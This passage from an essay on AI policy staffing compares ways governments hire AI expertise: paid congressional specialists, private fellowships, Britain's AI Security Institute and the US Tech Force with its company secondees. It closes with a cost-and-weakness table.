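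Kosar would rather Congress hired its own experts, since it sets its own budget and decides how large its support agencies should be. Hiring 100 specialists at $150,000 each, roughly the 2027 cost of a regular Horizon fellow, would cost $15 million a year. That is less than the old technology office cost in its final year, even before adjusting for inflation. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, broadly agrees, and told Roll Call that such expertise "needs to live in-house".

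The main obstacle to putting 100 specialists on the congressional payroll is that voters dislike a bigger congressional staff. Pay is also an obstacle, because although Congress could probably fill the posts, AI companies could hire away the best people after two or three years. Specialists paid by Congress would still be easier to trust than those with private sponsors, because no one else would pay their salaries and senators' offices would have no outside funder to report. Congress could also assign them to any subject, including those no foundation cares about.

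Private fellowships may let Congress avoid the expense of creating these posts. Sponsors could reduce this risk by charging host offices a rising share of the salary, perhaps a quarter in the second year and half in the third. The rules would make this awkward, since a House committee currently cannot pay even a fellow's travel costs. Sponsors could also give priority to offices that promise to advertise a permanent post. Either approach would show whether offices value the work enough to pay for it.

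### Governments that pay more, or borrow from companies

The exemption from civil service pay limits helps Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, hire people from companies without needing a private sponsor. The government funds the institute and ministers set its priorities, so no donor decides which risks it studies. But the institute hires from the same small group of specialists as the companies whose models it tests, and its staff may want to work for those companies later. Higher pay reduces that temptation but does not remove it, and ordinary departments must still work within the usual limits.

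Germany kept its equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment and was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT appeared. In Canada, a group of about a dozen AI experts regularly advises policymakers. Both arrangements are probably much cheaper than a large institute, though a small group can cover only a limited amount of legislation.

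The largest public scheme in the United States is Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to bring technologists into federal agencies for two years. FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios touts 'incredible' interest in Tech Force* reports that the first cohort was expected to have about 1,000 people, nearly 30 times the size of Horizon's 2026 cohort. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House subcommittee that more than 35,000 people had expressed interest. Tech Force covers government technology in general, so only some recruits are likely to work on AI and fewer on AI policy.

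Critics doubt that the recruitment adds much to the expertise the government had before. The administration had already closed 18F, a team that built digital services for agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's centre for testing AI, had fired more than 400 people, according to Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Amy Paris, who had worked for the U.S. Digital Service, asked what the recruits would do differently from "the services that they replaced". Kratsios said that the cuts and the recruitment were separate issues. A recruit who replaces a dismissed specialist does not add to the government's expertise and may know less about how the agency works.

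Companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI agreed to let some employees serve in Tech Force. This lowers the cost of finding skilled people, but it creates sharper conflicts of interest than a foundation's grant. An OpenAI engineer who expects to return in two years has a personal reason to avoid annoying OpenAI. If she remained its employee while in government, section 208 would keep her out of particular matters that affected its finances, but it would not stop her from giving general advice that suited the industry. FedScoop does not report whether the companies would keep paying these employees or hold their jobs open, which would affect how strictly the law treated them.

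The administration complains that private donors with an agenda put people near power through effective altruism. Tech Force deserves the same scrutiny, since it takes staff from companies with a direct financial interest in AI rules.

| Option | Cost | Who sets the priorities | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Office of Technology Assessment | Close to $100m a year | Both parties in Congress | A hostile majority could abolish it |
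| Government Accountability Office team | Salaries of more than 100 staff | Congress | Works outside members' offices |
| 100 specialists on Congress's payroll | About $15m a year at Horizon's 2027 rate | The members who hire them | Companies can offer more |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Above normal civil service pay | Ministers | Staff may move to companies it tests |
| Tech Force | Public pay or company support for about 1,000 people | The administration | Recruits may return to AI companies |
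| Private placement fellowship | Nothing for the host | Donors choose subjects, hosts choose tasks | Few large donors |

Public employers could take over much of what the placement fellowships do if legislators and ministers wanted to pay for it, but they would be less likely to replace the earlier stages. Ruth, the hypothetical student, could apply for a job at the Government Accountability Office once she had shown she understood chip tracing. But she learned to write about it in a three-month research fellowship, which none of the schemes in the table would have paid for. Without the present donors, she would have needed funding from a university, a company or another foundation.
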